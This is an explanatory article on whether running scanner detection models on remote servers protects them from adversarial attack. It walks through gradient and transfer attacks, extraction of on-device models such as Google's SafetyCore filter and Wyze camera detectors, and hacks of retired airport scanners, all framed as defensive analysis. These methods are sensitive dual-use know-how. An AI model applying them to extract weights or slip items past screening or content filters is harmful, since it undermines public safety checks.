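# Remote inference as a defence for security scanners against adversarial attack

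## How a scanner's detection model is attacked, and where the model can run

Remote inference means running a machine-learning model on a server that the device's owner does not control. The device sends its data to the server and receives only the result. In security screening, the data is a scan of a bag or a body, and the result is a verdict on whether the scan shows a weapon, an explosive or some other prohibited item. Remote inference can also serve as a defence, because someone who buys or steals a scanner does not get the model with it. If the model ran inside the scanner, they might be able to copy it and take their time working out what it will miss.

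How much remote inference protects a scanner depends on how people attack its detection model. These attacks are easier to understand if you know how the scanner processes a bag.

### From X-ray beam to alarm

Take a carry-on bag on the belt of a computed tomography (CT) scanner. A rotating gantry takes hundreds of X-ray pictures of the bag from different angles, and a computer assembles them into a three-dimensional image. Standard checkpoint machines, as the trade magazine Airport Improvement explains, give basically a top view and a side view. Each picture records how much of the beam got through. A beam of initial intensity I₀ that crosses a thickness x of some material comes out with intensity

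I = I₀ · exp(−μx),

where μ depends on the material's density and atomic composition. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, draw the consequence for attackers: material, thickness and shape reach the image, while surface colour and printed pattern disappear. A patterned sticker that makes a camera system misread a road sign would leave almost no mark on an X-ray scan.

Software then searches the image. In the checked-baggage systems that the National Academies studied for the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the algorithm estimates the material properties of the items in a bag and compares them with TSA's criteria for explosives. To detect guns and knives, developers have turned to neural networks trained on labelled scans. Such a network returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and the scanner raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Researchers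 grade these detectors by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 for how well they find and label objects.

Any threshold setting trades missed threats against false alarms. TSA has put a high priority on detection and so accepts many false alarms. A National Academies committee that met in 2008 and 2009 reported TSA's estimate that each percentage point of the false alarm rate cost the government millions of dollars a year, mostly in staff time.

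When a checked bag sets off an alarm, a screener reviews its image and follows a protocol for clearing alarms on the screen. If the screener cannot clear the alarm, officers examine the bag by hand in an inspection room. Bags that the machine cannot judge, for instance because the X-rays fail to penetrate a solid object, go straight to inspection. Officers have a larger role at checkpoints. TSA's *Computed Tomography* page describes a 3-D image that officers can rotate 360 degrees, and the software highlights suspicious items in it. An officer who looks at every image can catch an item that the model missed.

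Human review of scanner images may become rarer. At a demonstration in Arlington, Virginia, TSA staff showed a concept called "image on alarm only", in which the officer sees an image only if the software raises an alarm. SeeTrue (2026), which sells AI screening software, announced in June that TSA and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had used its version in a field assessment at Nashville International Airport. If the model in such a lane raises no alarm for a bag containing a weapon, no officer sees the image. Human review has weaknesses too. The National Academies cite studies suggesting that screeners who have come to expect harmless alarms may be less likely to recognise a real threat.

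### The terms of art

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Inference means running the trained model on a new input. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and knows how the network's layers fit together can run the model on any computer and get the answers the scanner would give.

An adversarial example is an input, or a physical object that goes through the scanner, designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Much of the research literature also requires the change to be too small for a person to notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue against including this condition in the definition, because real attackers seldom face it. They sort attackers by what each one is free to change. A smuggler comes closest to their "content-constrained" case, and can put anything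 in the bag as long as the prohibited item is still there and still works. Whether the bag must also look ordinary depends on whether a person will see the image. Gilmer and colleagues add that camouflage and disguise can also deceive human inspectors.

A smuggler also cannot edit pixels. The change has to be made physically and still work once the sensor has recorded it, and for some years it was unclear whether finely computed changes would. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor light, and fed the photographs to an image classifier. The classifier still got a large fraction of them wrong, although the attack did not account for the camera. Liu and colleagues later did something comparable for X-rays, using printed metal objects.

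An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's weights and can compute with them, and black-box if the attacker lacks the weights and works from the model's answers or from a substitute model. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), a white-box attacker also knows the training data, and a range of "gray-box" attacks covers partial knowledge. For scanners, access to the weights is what matters, because an attacker might get them from a stolen machine.

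Black-box attackers have two main methods. In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly adjusts an input based on the hidden model's answers. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model, designs an adversarial example against it, and then uses that example on the hidden model, hoping that both models make the same mistake. An attacker may also try to turn a black-box problem into a white-box one through model extraction, which means obtaining a model's weights, or a close copy of its behaviour, from a device or from the model's answers.

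A robust model keeps giving the right answer under attack, usually because it was trained on adversarial examples with the correct labels. NIST counts this training among the few defences that have held up, though it takes a lot of compute and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Robust training makes the model harder for anyone to mislead, including someone who has the weights, while remote inference tries to keep attackers from getting the weights.

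### Three places for the model

The detection model can run inside the scanner, on a server at the same site, or on a server elsewhere, and its location determines who can access which parts of the system.

| Where the model runs | Who can reach the weights | Who can send inputs | Who sees the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the scanner (on-device inference) | Whoever holds the machine, if they can get past its protections; the maker and its technicians | Whoever holds the machine, as often as they like | Whoever holds the machine, in as much detail as the software exposes |
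| On a server at the site | The site's administrators, the model's supplier, and intruders on the local network | Every connected scanner, and any other device that can pose as one | Officers at the workstations and the site's administrators |
| On a distant server (remote inference) | The server's operator, and anyone who breaks into the server | Scanners with valid credentials, including one in the wrong hands | The site gets the result; the server's operator can keep a record of every request |

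The table omits passengers, who have a little access in all three cases. Anyone can put a bag on the belt and watch whether an officer pulls it aside. Studying a model this way is slow and risky, because each failed attempt leads officers to the item.

Scanners have normally run their detection models on the device itself. TSA's *Open Architecture Roadmap* (2023) describes an acquisition system that largely buys self-contained units with the vendor's own hardware and software. It also reports 2,360 checkpoint lanes in the United States. Installing a model in every lane would create more than two thousand copies, and someone would have to guard each one during service and wipe it afterwards. Anyone who owns a scanner that was never wiped can test its model in private for years, possibly without the maker or any airport finding out. Encryption and protected chips may make the model harder to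 extract, but they do not stop the owner from running repeated scans on the machine.

TSA plans to move the algorithms out of the scanner. Its roadmap describes a computing platform called the Threat Recognition System, which would receive scans from the screening equipment in a common file format called DICOS, run detection algorithms on them, and send a report to a common workstation. The algorithms can come from different companies. Companies have already begun to sell detection software for other firms' scanners. SeeTrue (2026) announced in July that TSA had certified SeeTrue's prohibited-item software for use with a CT scanner made by Analogic.

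TSA's plan does not require the platform to be in a particular location, so a rack in the airport's own server room would satisfy it. That would help against someone who buys a second-hand scanner, because the machine would not contain the detection model. It would help much less against insiders or someone who gets onto the airport's network, and a single break-in could then expose every algorithm in the suite. TSA lists better cybersecurity among the requirements for a networked system. A site server also does not strictly count as remote inference if the scanner's owner controls it, because the owner still has the weights.

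When the model runs on a remote server, the scanner's owner never has the weights. Someone who acquires a scanner that can still log in can query the model, but the server's operator can monitor, slow down or block those queries. The operator also chooses how much each response contains, from a full list of boxes and scores to just an alarm. However, the checkpoint then depends on a network connection and another organisation's computers.

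Remote inference is different from remote screening, which TSA's roadmap mentions as a way to get more use out of its equipment. In remote screening, an officer in another room or city reviews the images, but the model may still run in the scanner.

Running the model remotely does not prevent a transfer attack, because the attacker develops it on a surrogate model, and people with no access to the scanner or the server can get data to train one. Liu and colleagues list several collections of X-ray images that researchers have released, including one of 45,364 images from airport scanners. FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans* reported in July 2026 that manufacturers and outside AI developers can request a new set of 250 synthetic scans that mirror the output of TSA's own machines. The scans are meant to improve detection, but good data also improves surrogates.

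### What the weights are worth to an attacker

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a simple linear model to explain why small changes to an image can have a large effect. A linear detector multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. Suppose also that the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

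An attacker who has the weights knows the sign of each one. Where the weight is positive the attacker darkens the pixel by 0.02, and where it is negative the attacker brightens it by the same amount. Every one of these changes pushes the score down by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, and together they lower it by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.0.

In the general formula, the score moves by the permitted change to each pixel times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the total effect grows with every pixel added, so small changes can add up to a large shift in the score.

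An attacker without the weights has to guess which way to change each pixel. Each change still moves the score by 0.0002, but it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so most of the changes cancel. The average total effect is zero, and the typical effect, measured by the standard deviation, is 0.0002 times the square root of 10,000, or 0.02. That is a hundredth of what the attacker with the weights achieved by changing the same pixels by the same amounts, and half the time the guesses raise the score.

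A surrogate falls in between. If it gives the right sign for 60% of the pixels, then 6,000 changes lower the score and 4,000 raise it. The score falls by 0.4, as it would from 2,000 well-chosen changes alone. With 75% of the signs right, it would fall by 1.0, and with a surrogate no better than chance, it would not fall on average.

Whether a drop of 0.4 is enough depends on how far above the threshold the bag's scan scores. At 0.3 above, an attacker with the surrogate gets the bag through, while one who guesses would need a drop fifteen times the typical size. At 1.0 above, an attack using the surrogate fails, but one using the real weights succeeds easily. Above 2.0, no attacker succeeds within the permitted change. For this detector and this surrogate, hiding the weights therefore helps only with scans that score between 0.4 and 2.0 above the threshold.

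An attacker who lacks the weights can also use the detector's answers. If the hidden detector returns its exact score, the attacker can change one pixel at a time and see which way the score moves. About 10,000 queries reveal every weight, not just its sign, which amounts to model extraction. If the detector returns only "alarm" or "no alarm", a shift of 0.0002 in the score leaves the answer unchanged unless the score was already almost exactly at the threshold, so the attacker must first find such a scan. NIST distinguishes these as score-based and decision-based attacks. Both work on real networks, and the efficient methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries because they do not go pixel by pixel. Researchers have usually tested these attacks on cloud image classifiers.

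### Networks that are only partly linear

Real detection networks have many layers and are not linear, so the effect of brightening one pixel depends on all the others. The attacker therefore uses the gradient instead of a fixed list of weights. The gradient lists how much the score would change if each pixel alone changed slightly. Computing it takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back, and both passes use the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method then moves every pixel by the permitted amount in the direction given by the sign of its value in the gradient, as the attacker did with the weights in the linear example. The method changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph, without changing any pixel by more than the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

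Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the attack also works on neural networks because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network that read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples. Linearity may not be the whole explanation, and NIST also mentions the view that networks rely on image features that do not match what people perceive.

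Experiments by Kurakin and colleagues show that the gradient at the starting image reliably predicts a classifier's behaviour only close to that image. They attacked a classifier on 50,000 photographs, and a single gradient step of 2 brightness levels out of 255 cut its accuracy by half. A step of 32 levels left accuracy at about the same level, although in a linear network it would have moved the score sixteen times as far. Attackers who have the weights can instead take many small steps and compute a new gradient after each. One version of that attack defeated the classifier on most images even with small changes. An attacker without the weights cannot compute the gradient directly, and has to estimate it from queries or take it from a surrogate model.

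The 60% figure for the surrogate was also invented for the arithmetic. In practice, how often examples designed on one network fool another varies a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one digit reader in the ordinary way and another on adversarial examples to make it robust. Examples designed on the ordinary network caused errors in the robust one 19.6% of the time, compared with 40.9% in the other direction. NIST cites work that attributes such differences to how vulnerable the target is to begin with and how complex the surrogate is. The defender can control the target's vulnerability wherever the model runs.

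Three properties of the linear example also hold for real networks. First, many small changes add up if the attacker knows which direction to push each one. Second, random changes of the same size do very little. Kurakin and colleagues note that images with much stronger random noise cause far fewer errors than adversarial images. Third, an attacker with partial knowledge has a partial effect, which may or may not be enough for the attack to succeed.

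Gilmer and colleagues add that an attack that does not depend on the defender's current model produces inputs of a fixed kind, so the defender can collect samples and train a new model on them. An attacker who has the current weights can respond to each new model with a new attack. Keeping the weights secret can therefore help even where attacks built on surrogate models work, provided that the defender notices the attacks and keeps updating the model.

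Some attackers use none of these methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial system that detects fraudulent web pages by how they look. Among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images instead of computing gradients. The equivalent at a checkpoint is ordinary concealment, which requires no knowledge of the model.

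A person who wants a scanner to miss something can extract the model's weights from a machine, design the attack on a surrogate model, query the hidden model until an input evades detection, or fall back on simple disguise. Which of these methods does moving the model to a server prevent?

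## An airport body scanner bought on eBay

In 2012 a group of computer scientists bought a full-body scanner of a type then used at US airports and began looking for ways to evade it. The scanner had no neural network. It turned its sensor's signal into an image, which an officer inspected. The study therefore shows what attackers gain from owning a scanner even when it contains no weights to extract, and how much of that advantage would remain if a model on a server inspected the images instead.

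### Buying the machine and practising on it

The scanner was a Secure 1000, made by Rapiscan Systems. Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues (2014), in *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner*, report that they bought it from an eBay seller who had acquired it at a surplus auction from a US government facility in Europe. It was unused and came with manuals and detailed schematics, which helped them understand how it worked. Hopton, in *Airport Body Scanner Bought On EBay Raises Security Alarm*, gives the asking price as $49,500 plus $2,000 shipping. In a December 2014 talk, transcribed by C3Subtitles, members of the team said the project had taken about a year and a half, under $200,000 and some graduate students' time.

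For about seven months of that time, TSA still had the same type of scanner at its checkpoints. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Transportation Security Administration's Use of Back Scatter Units* (2012) reported 247 of them at 39 airports.

Unlike an ordinary baggage scanner, the Secure 1000 measures the X-rays that bounce back off a person, a method called backscatter imaging. A narrow beam sweeps over the body line by line for about six seconds, and eight large detectors record how strongly each point scatters it. The operator gets a greyscale image of 160 by 480 pixels, in which each pixel's brightness depends mostly on the atomic composition of whatever the beam hit.

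Mowery and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker. A naive attacker carries a weapon as if the scanner were not there. Guns, knives and blocks of explosive carried this way showed up in the images, as they had when Sandia National Laboratories tested a prototype in 1991. An adaptive attacker knows how the machine works, runs trial scans, looks at the images and adjusts. The team played this role, using disabled firearms, knives and a putty that mimics plastic explosive under X-rays. They placed these on a dummy torso until the final scans, when they used one of the lead researchers instead.

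The team found three ways to exploit backscatter imaging and used them to hide firearms, knives, explosive simulants and detonators. The evidence is the scan images, which show little or no sign of these items. The paper gives no miss rate for trained screeners, so we can't tell from it how often an attacker would get past an alert officer.

All three techniques exploit a limit of the sensor. Materials that scatter X-rays about equally look the same in its images. Mowery and colleagues recommend scanning each person from more directions and adding a metal detector. Together these would stop only some of the attacks, and the extra scans would nearly halve the number of people a checkpoint could process.

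A blogger, Jonathan Corbett, and two physicists, Leon Kaufman and Joseph Carlson, who worked from published scans, had already described some of these attacks without access to a machine, and the team confirmed the weaknesses they described. Keeping the scanner's workings secret had not prevented that. But the team was surprised to find that its own first attempts at a new idea were often visible, and that concealment became reliable only after repeated trials and adjustments. The team concluded that keeping the machine away from attackers might be an effective defence even if everyone knew how the machine worked. They also left a few details out of the paper so that it would not serve as a recipe for someone without a machine to test on.

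Hovav Shacham, one of the researchers, said in the team's press release, *Researchers find security flaws in backscatter X-ray scanners*, that the designers seem to have assumed that attackers could not get a Secure 1000 to refine their methods. According to the paper, attackers could also refine them through a dishonest operator or repeated attempts at real checkpoints.

### Malicious software and leaked images

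The operator's console on the team's machine was a PC running MS-DOS in a locked cabinet. The researchers picked the lock in under ten seconds. The operator's program did not ask for a password before running scans, and nothing checked whether someone had replaced it. In about one person-month, they wrote a copy that looked identical on the screen but saved every scan to a hidden place on the disk. When a scan contained a certain pattern, the copy showed the operator a stored, harmless image instead. A person wearing that pattern under their clothes could therefore hide anything else they carried from the operator.

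TSA's own units ran Windows and different software. TSA was also replacing the officer who looked at the images with automated target recognition, software that searches the scan for potential threats. According to Blogger Bob (2011) on TSA's blog, a monitor attached to the scanner would show these threats marked on a generic outline of a person, so TSA would no longer need an officer in a separate room. Rapiscan could not provide such software for the Secure 1000 by the 2013 deadline, and TSA withdrew the machines. Mowery and colleagues point out that automated recognition would make an attacker's job easier, because malicious software could suppress the marks instead of having to substitute a convincing image.

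The team also tried to make the scanner deliver a higher dose of radiation, with less success. A separate control board runs the X-ray tube, and the console can command it to start a scan but not to hold the beam at a chosen height. The board's program is under 32 kilobytes and handles its inputs correctly. The team searched at length for a way to exploit it from the console and found none, which they credit to the simple, modular design. They wrote replacement firmware that disabled every safety interlock, but installing it required opening the scanner and swapping a chip. They recommend removing the firmware's ability to override the interlocks.

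Images leaked in two ways. The team recovered scans that had been incompletely deleted from the console's drive during manufacturing. It also placed a small X-ray detector next to the scanner and reconstructed a rough image of the subject from the scattered radiation, without touching the scanner's software. That image was much less detailed than the scanner's own, but the researchers think a larger detector that still fits in a suitcase might produce a good enough one.

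The team reported its findings to Rapiscan and DHS in May 2014, three months before publication. According to the talk, they received little response beyond an email asking whose idea the study was and who had funded it. TSA said publicly that its machines had special software that nobody else could get. The team replied in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the main problems come from the physics of backscatter and so almost certainly affect every version. This is a good answer for the concealment attacks but a weaker one for the console software, because the team never examined TSA's version.

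The DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) told Congress that covert tests in 2011 had found significant vulnerabilities in the body scanners of that time. It did not describe them.

### Where the retired scanners went

TSA had 251 Secure 1000s to get rid of. By late August 2014 it had passed 165 to other agencies, including 161 to state surplus agencies and local police, according to Nextgov's *Surplus TSA airport scanner missed initial data scrubbing* (2014). Regulations required TSA to remove sensitive data first. Inspectors traced one unit by its serial number to a state warehouse in North Carolina and found that it might still contain sensitive data. A week after they reported this, a TSA official went there and removed the hard drive. Representative Bennie Thompson, who had requested the inspection, said in the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *TSA's Removal of Rapiscan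 Body Scanners Not Without Hiccups* (2014) that sensitive information could have got out if the inspectors had not been looking.

Meanwhile the price fell. In December 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier noted a government-surplus unit on eBay for $8,000 (*Rapiscan Full-Body Scanner for Sale*, 2014). FlyerTalk's *You Can Now Purchase Your Very Own TSA Body Scanner* describes a listing at $7,995 for the version TSA had used. Later that month a member of the team said in the talk that one was on sale for $4,000. Mowery and colleagues doubt that stricter purchase controls would keep determined attackers from getting a machine, because staff at every site that uses one also have access.

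### A baggage scanner for $300

Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle, of the security company Qualys, bought a Rapiscan 522B, an X-ray machine for carry-on bags. According to FileHippo, they paid only $300 because the reseller thought it was broken. The machine ran Windows 98. Dark Reading's *TSA Carry-On Baggage Scanners Easy To Hack* (2014) reports that it stored user names and passwords in plain text, and that a flaw in the login screen let the two men log in without a valid password.

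Their main concern was a training feature called Threat Image Projection. Screeners rarely see a real weapon, so the software occasionally inserts a picture of one into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener should flag it, and the machine then shows that it was a test. The feature has to be able to change what the screener sees, so someone who took control of it could cover a real weapon with an image of something harmless, such as socks in Security Magazine's example. They could also add weapons to the images of innocent passengers' bags and disrupt the checkpoint.

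The feature had already caused an accidental shutdown in April 2006, when a screener in Atlanta saw what looked like a bomb. *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (Schneier, 2006) explains that the words "This is a test" normally appear after a short delay, but the software failed to display them. Screeners searched the bags on the belt and found nothing. Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, and AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown* reports at least 120 affected flights. The staff followed their procedure, but they had no independent way to check what the screen showed.

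Rapiscan disputed the findings about the 522B, denying that the login flaw existed and suggesting that the researchers' machine was misconfigured. Peter Kant, an executive vice president, said the attack would not work because an algorithm controls how the software uses each training image. According to Softpedia's *Security Experts Show How Hackers Can Trick X Ray Machines*, the researchers replied that each image comes with a file of instructions for the software, and that they could edit this file.

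TSA spokesman Ross Feinstein said that the agency used its own version of the software, that nobody else could buy it, and that TSA removed it from every unit before disposal. He made the last of these claims in February 2014. According to the December talk, the unwiped body scanner had already been in the North Carolina warehouse for months. The scanner was a different product from the 522B, so TSA may have kept its word on the 522B, but its removal procedure had failed at least once.

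According to Rios (2014) in *Pulling the Curtain on Airport Security*, either TSA did not know about the flaws, or it had fixed them in its own copies without telling the manufacturers, which left every other customer exposed. Rios put most of the blame on TSA because it sets the requirements for manufacturers and certifies what they build.

### Adding a server to these machines

Suppose that a model on a remote server had read the Secure 1000's scans. It would have had the same blind spots. Call the scanner's step from a scene to an image g, and the model's step from an image to a verdict f. If a person with a hidden weapon (a) and the same person without it (b) produce the same image, then g(a) = g(b), and so

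f(g(a)) = f(g(b)).

The model classifies both scans the same way, however well its maker trained it and wherever it runs. Noise makes any two real scans differ, but no model can use a difference that is lost in that noise.

An attacker can practise exploiting this kind of blind spot without the model, by scanning themselves with and without the item and comparing the two images. If the images match, no model will catch the item. The manufacturer could try to encrypt the scan before the machine's owner can see it, but the owner could still put another detector beside the scanner, as Mowery and colleagues did, and work from a rougher image. Better measurements are a stronger defence. Many baggage scanners combine a low-energy and a high-energy X-ray image, so an attacker has to make a prohibited item resemble something harmless in both, which the team considers much harder.

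Remote inference helps more when the concealment is imperfect. Many of the team's early attempts left something visible, and the researchers could judge for themselves whether an officer would notice it. If a model on a server had read the images, they would have seen the same trace without knowing whether it would raise an alarm. Losing that feedback would probably have made their attacks less reliable. This is an inference, because the team always saw its images and never had to beat a detector whose verdicts it could not see.

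The feedback stays hidden only if the server rejects requests from the attacker's machine. A server's operator could cut off all 251 retired scanners remotely, even belatedly if someone forgot. TSA had to send an official to North Carolina to retrieve a single hard drive. However, the scanners that went to courthouses and jails would still need working credentials, and a dishonest employee at any of these sites could practise on a live machine. If a scanner stored its credentials as carelessly as the 522B stored its passwords, a thief could use them until the operator noticed. Keeping the model inside the scanner would be less secure, because nobody could cut off a buyer's access to it.

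Malicious software on the console could defeat remote inference by sending the server a harmless image in place of the real scan, or by receiving an alarm and not displaying it. If someone misused the 522B's training feature, the server might still recognise the weapon in the original scan, but this would not help if its alarm reached the screener only through the compromised machine. The server does keep records that the attacker cannot edit from the checkpoint. The operator could check these for exact repeats, because the team's program reused a stored image, and for alarms that were not followed by a search. To stop the attack as it happens, the scanner would have to sign each scan before the console handles it, and alarms would have to reach the officers without passing through the console.

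Remote inference would not stop radiation from reaching a detector in a nearby suitcase, and it would create a new privacy problem. The scanner would send every image of someone's naked body to another organisation, which may store it, whereas recognition software inside the scanner can process the image without it leaving the machine. But a scanner that used a remote model would not need to keep any images, so a second-hand buyer might find fewer on its drive.

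TSA defended the 522B partly by saying that its units were not networked. Softpedia questioned this because a network called TSANet links about 500 TSA offices and airports. Tom's Guide's *Airport X-Ray Scanners Are Vulnerable to Hackers* also describes TSA's devices as running on that network, which is closed to the public and which Rios did not try to enter. Scanners that used a remote model would need a network connection, so TSA could no longer rely on isolation. TSA's record with connected equipment is poor. Defense Daily's *DHS IG report finds continued security deficiencies in TSA management* describes a 2016 audit in which inspectors found unpatched software and inadequate oversight of contractors in the system that TSA uses to monitor its screening equipment centrally.

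## Vision models extracted from a phone, a home camera and protected chips

Unlike the Secure 1000, phones and home cameras often contain a vision model, and their owners can examine them for as long as they like. Researchers found the models in an Android phone and a brand of home camera by looking through files. Reading a model's weights from a chip's circuits takes far more work.

### Google's filter for sensitive images

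Google introduced SafetyCore, a system service for Android phones, in November 2024. Apps can use it to check whether an image is sensitive, for instance because it shows nudity. Google Messages, the first app to use it, blurs an incoming image and shows a warning if the model flags it. The model runs on the phone, so Google does not have to collect people's private pictures to check them.

In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) describe extracting the model from a Google Pixel 6. Most companies that put models on phones run them with one of a few standard programs, called inference engines, each of which reads files in its own recognisable format. The team searched the files that SafetyCore had downloaded and found an unencrypted TensorFlow Lite model with all its weights.

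The file didn't explain the model's outputs, so the team had to work out what they meant. The model took a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returned four scores between 0 and 1. Its layers resembled those of ResNet, a family of image classifiers. Explicit test images pushed some of the scores above 0.5, while harmless ones did not. From this the team inferred which loss function Google had probably used in training. A loss function measures how wrong a model's answer is, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can use the same function to find changes to an image that increase the loss.

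The phone's copy also stored its weights as 8-bit integers, which save memory and computing time. This compression, called quantisation, discards some precision and prevents an attacker from computing gradients directly. But the file has to include the two numbers needed to interpret the integers, a scale s and a zero point z. Anyone can use them to turn a stored integer q back into an approximate weight w:

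w ≈ s · (q − z).

For example, with a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 10, a stored 35 stands for a weight of about 0.5, and the rounding error is at most 0.01. The team rebuilt the whole model this way with existing conversion tools and saw no significant difference between it and the original.

They then used projected gradient descent, a many-step gradient attack that limits the total change to each pixel, to alter three harmless images until the extracted model classified them as explicit. When they sent these images to an Android phone, Google Messages blurred all three.

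The same method should work in the other direction and get an explicit image past the filter. The team says it does but, for ethical reasons, did not show it. They also claim that an attacker could bypass the filter with any image, but they show only three examples and give no success rate on a larger set. The three images show that the extracted copy was close enough to the real model for an attack on one to work on the other.

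The attack relied on editing the image file directly, and the team had to avoid JPEG compression because it would have removed part of the change. A change made with a physical object would have to survive much more than compression between the conveyor belt and the model.

According to Guyomard and colleagues, every Android phone with SafetyCore has the same model, so an attacker who extracts it once can prepare attacks on all of them. Scanners would share this weakness if the same model were installed in every checkpoint lane. Guyomard and colleagues note that adversarial examples may stop working when the developer releases a new version. But an attacker whose phone receives the update can extract the new version too.

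The team also tried and failed to reconstruct typical training images from the weights. They suggest that the images in each category were too varied for the method to converge on one picture. So the extraction exposed the filter to attack without revealing the sensitive pictures that Google had presumably trained it on.

### Wyze home cameras

Wyze sells inexpensive security cameras that can alert their owners when a person appears. In *AI'll Be Watching You*, Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) at the AI security company HiddenLayer looked for the person-detection model in these cameras.

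The team started with an older camera, the V3, because open-source tools could give them full control of it. One folder held the detection program, its settings, and a library (a file of code that other programs use) containing a large block of data. They confirmed that this data was the model by studying how the camera's software loaded it. They also watched the camera download the files from Wyze. The download request relied on public details such as the product model and firmware version, so the team could get the files for a newer camera, the V3 Pro, straight from the manufacturer.

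The team had the model file but could not run it on a computer, because the V3 Pro's software depends on a special chip that they could not emulate. Instead they took control of a V3 Pro through a flaw in its set-up process and sent their own images to the model on the camera. Wyze had patched this flaw in January 2024, before the team could report it, but the team had not updated their camera. The same flaw was also in the next camera, the V4, and Wyze patched it again after HiddenLayer reported it.

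With control of the camera, the team could read the model's confidence score for each detection, which the camera's owner never sees. They found that the camera alerts its owner to a person only if the score is above 0.5. They could also cover parts of a picture to see what the model responded to. A face alone, for instance, did not trigger a person detection.

The team next looked for pictures of other things that would lower the person score. They tested candidates digitally, printed the best ones, and had someone hold them up in front of the camera. With one printed picture, the model detected no person at all. With another, the person score fell to 0.45, just too low for an alert. When the team digitally blanked out the printed pictures in the recorded images, the scores rose to 0.82 and 0.81. The blank areas hid just as much of the person, so the content of the pictures had lowered the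 scores.

However, the effect varied with distance and angle, and even a slight change of position could undo it. Tracey and colleagues concluded that these pictures were impractical for a real attack.

These were black-box experiments, because the team used the model's answers and computed no gradients. But the team could see exact scores, make unlimited attempts and work without alerting a homeowner. A stranger in front of someone else's camera has none of these advantages. A server that limited requests and returned only alerts would have removed the first two.

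Once the team controlled the camera, they could suppress detections by changing the thresholds in the settings files, and make a person appear as a package by changing the labels. Neither change required misleading the model. Like the malicious console software for the Secure 1000, this works only on a device that the attacker already controls. A picture that reliably hid people would work on every camera with the same model.

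### Encrypting the weights

If Google and Wyze had encrypted their model files, a copied file would have been unreadable and a search for familiar formats would have found nothing. But the device would still have had to decrypt the weights before the inference engine could run the model.

Guyomard and colleagues explain that someone with full control of a running device can intercept a model as the inference engine loads it. Most inference engines are open source, which makes the relevant part of the program easy to find. Interception works even if the device downloads the model each time and never stores it. The team did not need to do this for SafetyCore.

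The device also needs the decryption key, which is not always well hidden. Wyze encrypted its cameras' log files with a key stored in one of the camera's own programs. Tracey and colleagues found the key there, and it was the same on all the cameras they checked, so anyone who buys this kind of camera also gets a copy of the key.

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is an area of a processor meant to protect data while the processor is using it. Other software on the machine, even the operating system, cannot read this area. The processor encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to main memory. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) adds that an enclave can sign an attestation, a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted.

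A scanner manufacturer could use attestation to control who gets the weights. It would install them encrypted, keep the key on its own server, and release the key only to a genuine enclave running the approved software. The scanner's owner would then have a working detector but no readable copy of its weights.

Even a perfect enclave would not prevent query attacks or transfer attacks, although its software could limit the number of scans. In *Enhancing TinyML Security*, Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) found that attacks they had developed on a PC also worked against models on small, cheap devices. They argue that encryption and tamper-resistant hardware are not enough without defences in the model itself, such as adversarial training.

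### Reading weights from a chip

An attacker with the right equipment may be able to measure the weights in a running chip and the results calculated from them. One way to do this is through the scan chain, which is test circuitry (unrelated to security scanners) built into the chip. It links the chip's internal registers, the small stores that hold values during a calculation, so that engineers can read them and check that the chip works. In 2021, Potluri and Aysu showed in *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain* how to calculate a network's weights from these readings.

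Take one neuron in the first layer, with weight w on one input and bias b, a constant that the neuron adds. If the attacker sets every other input to zero and this one to c, the neuron's output is

f(c) = max(0, w · c + b).

When the output is above zero, a small increase δ in the input changes the output by w · δ. Two readings therefore give the weight:

w = (f(c + δ) − f(c)) / δ.

In one of Potluri and Aysu's examples, the output stays at zero until the input reaches 0.61. Readings beyond that point give a weight of 0.0385 and a bias of −0.0236. In deeper layers, each neuron receives signals from many others, so a pair of readings depends on many unknown weights. Potluri and Aysu therefore search for an input that switches on only one neuron in the previous layer, which isolates a single weight.

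They recovered the weights with errors below one ten-trillionth, but only in a software simulation of a chip, on simple networks with 210 to 100,480 parameters (weights and biases). They assumed the attacker was a company that tests chips for manufacturers and has access to the test mode and a map of the scan chain. They say that existing protections for the test circuits of cryptographic chips might stop the attack if designers adapted them and accepted the extra cost.

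An attacker can also measure a chip from outside, because its electromagnetic field varies slightly with the data it processes. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used this to recover weights from the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, two small Nvidia computers with graphics processors for running neural networks inside other devices. The chip cannot add up all the products of inputs and weights at once, so it calculates a series of partial sums,

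s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j · x_j,

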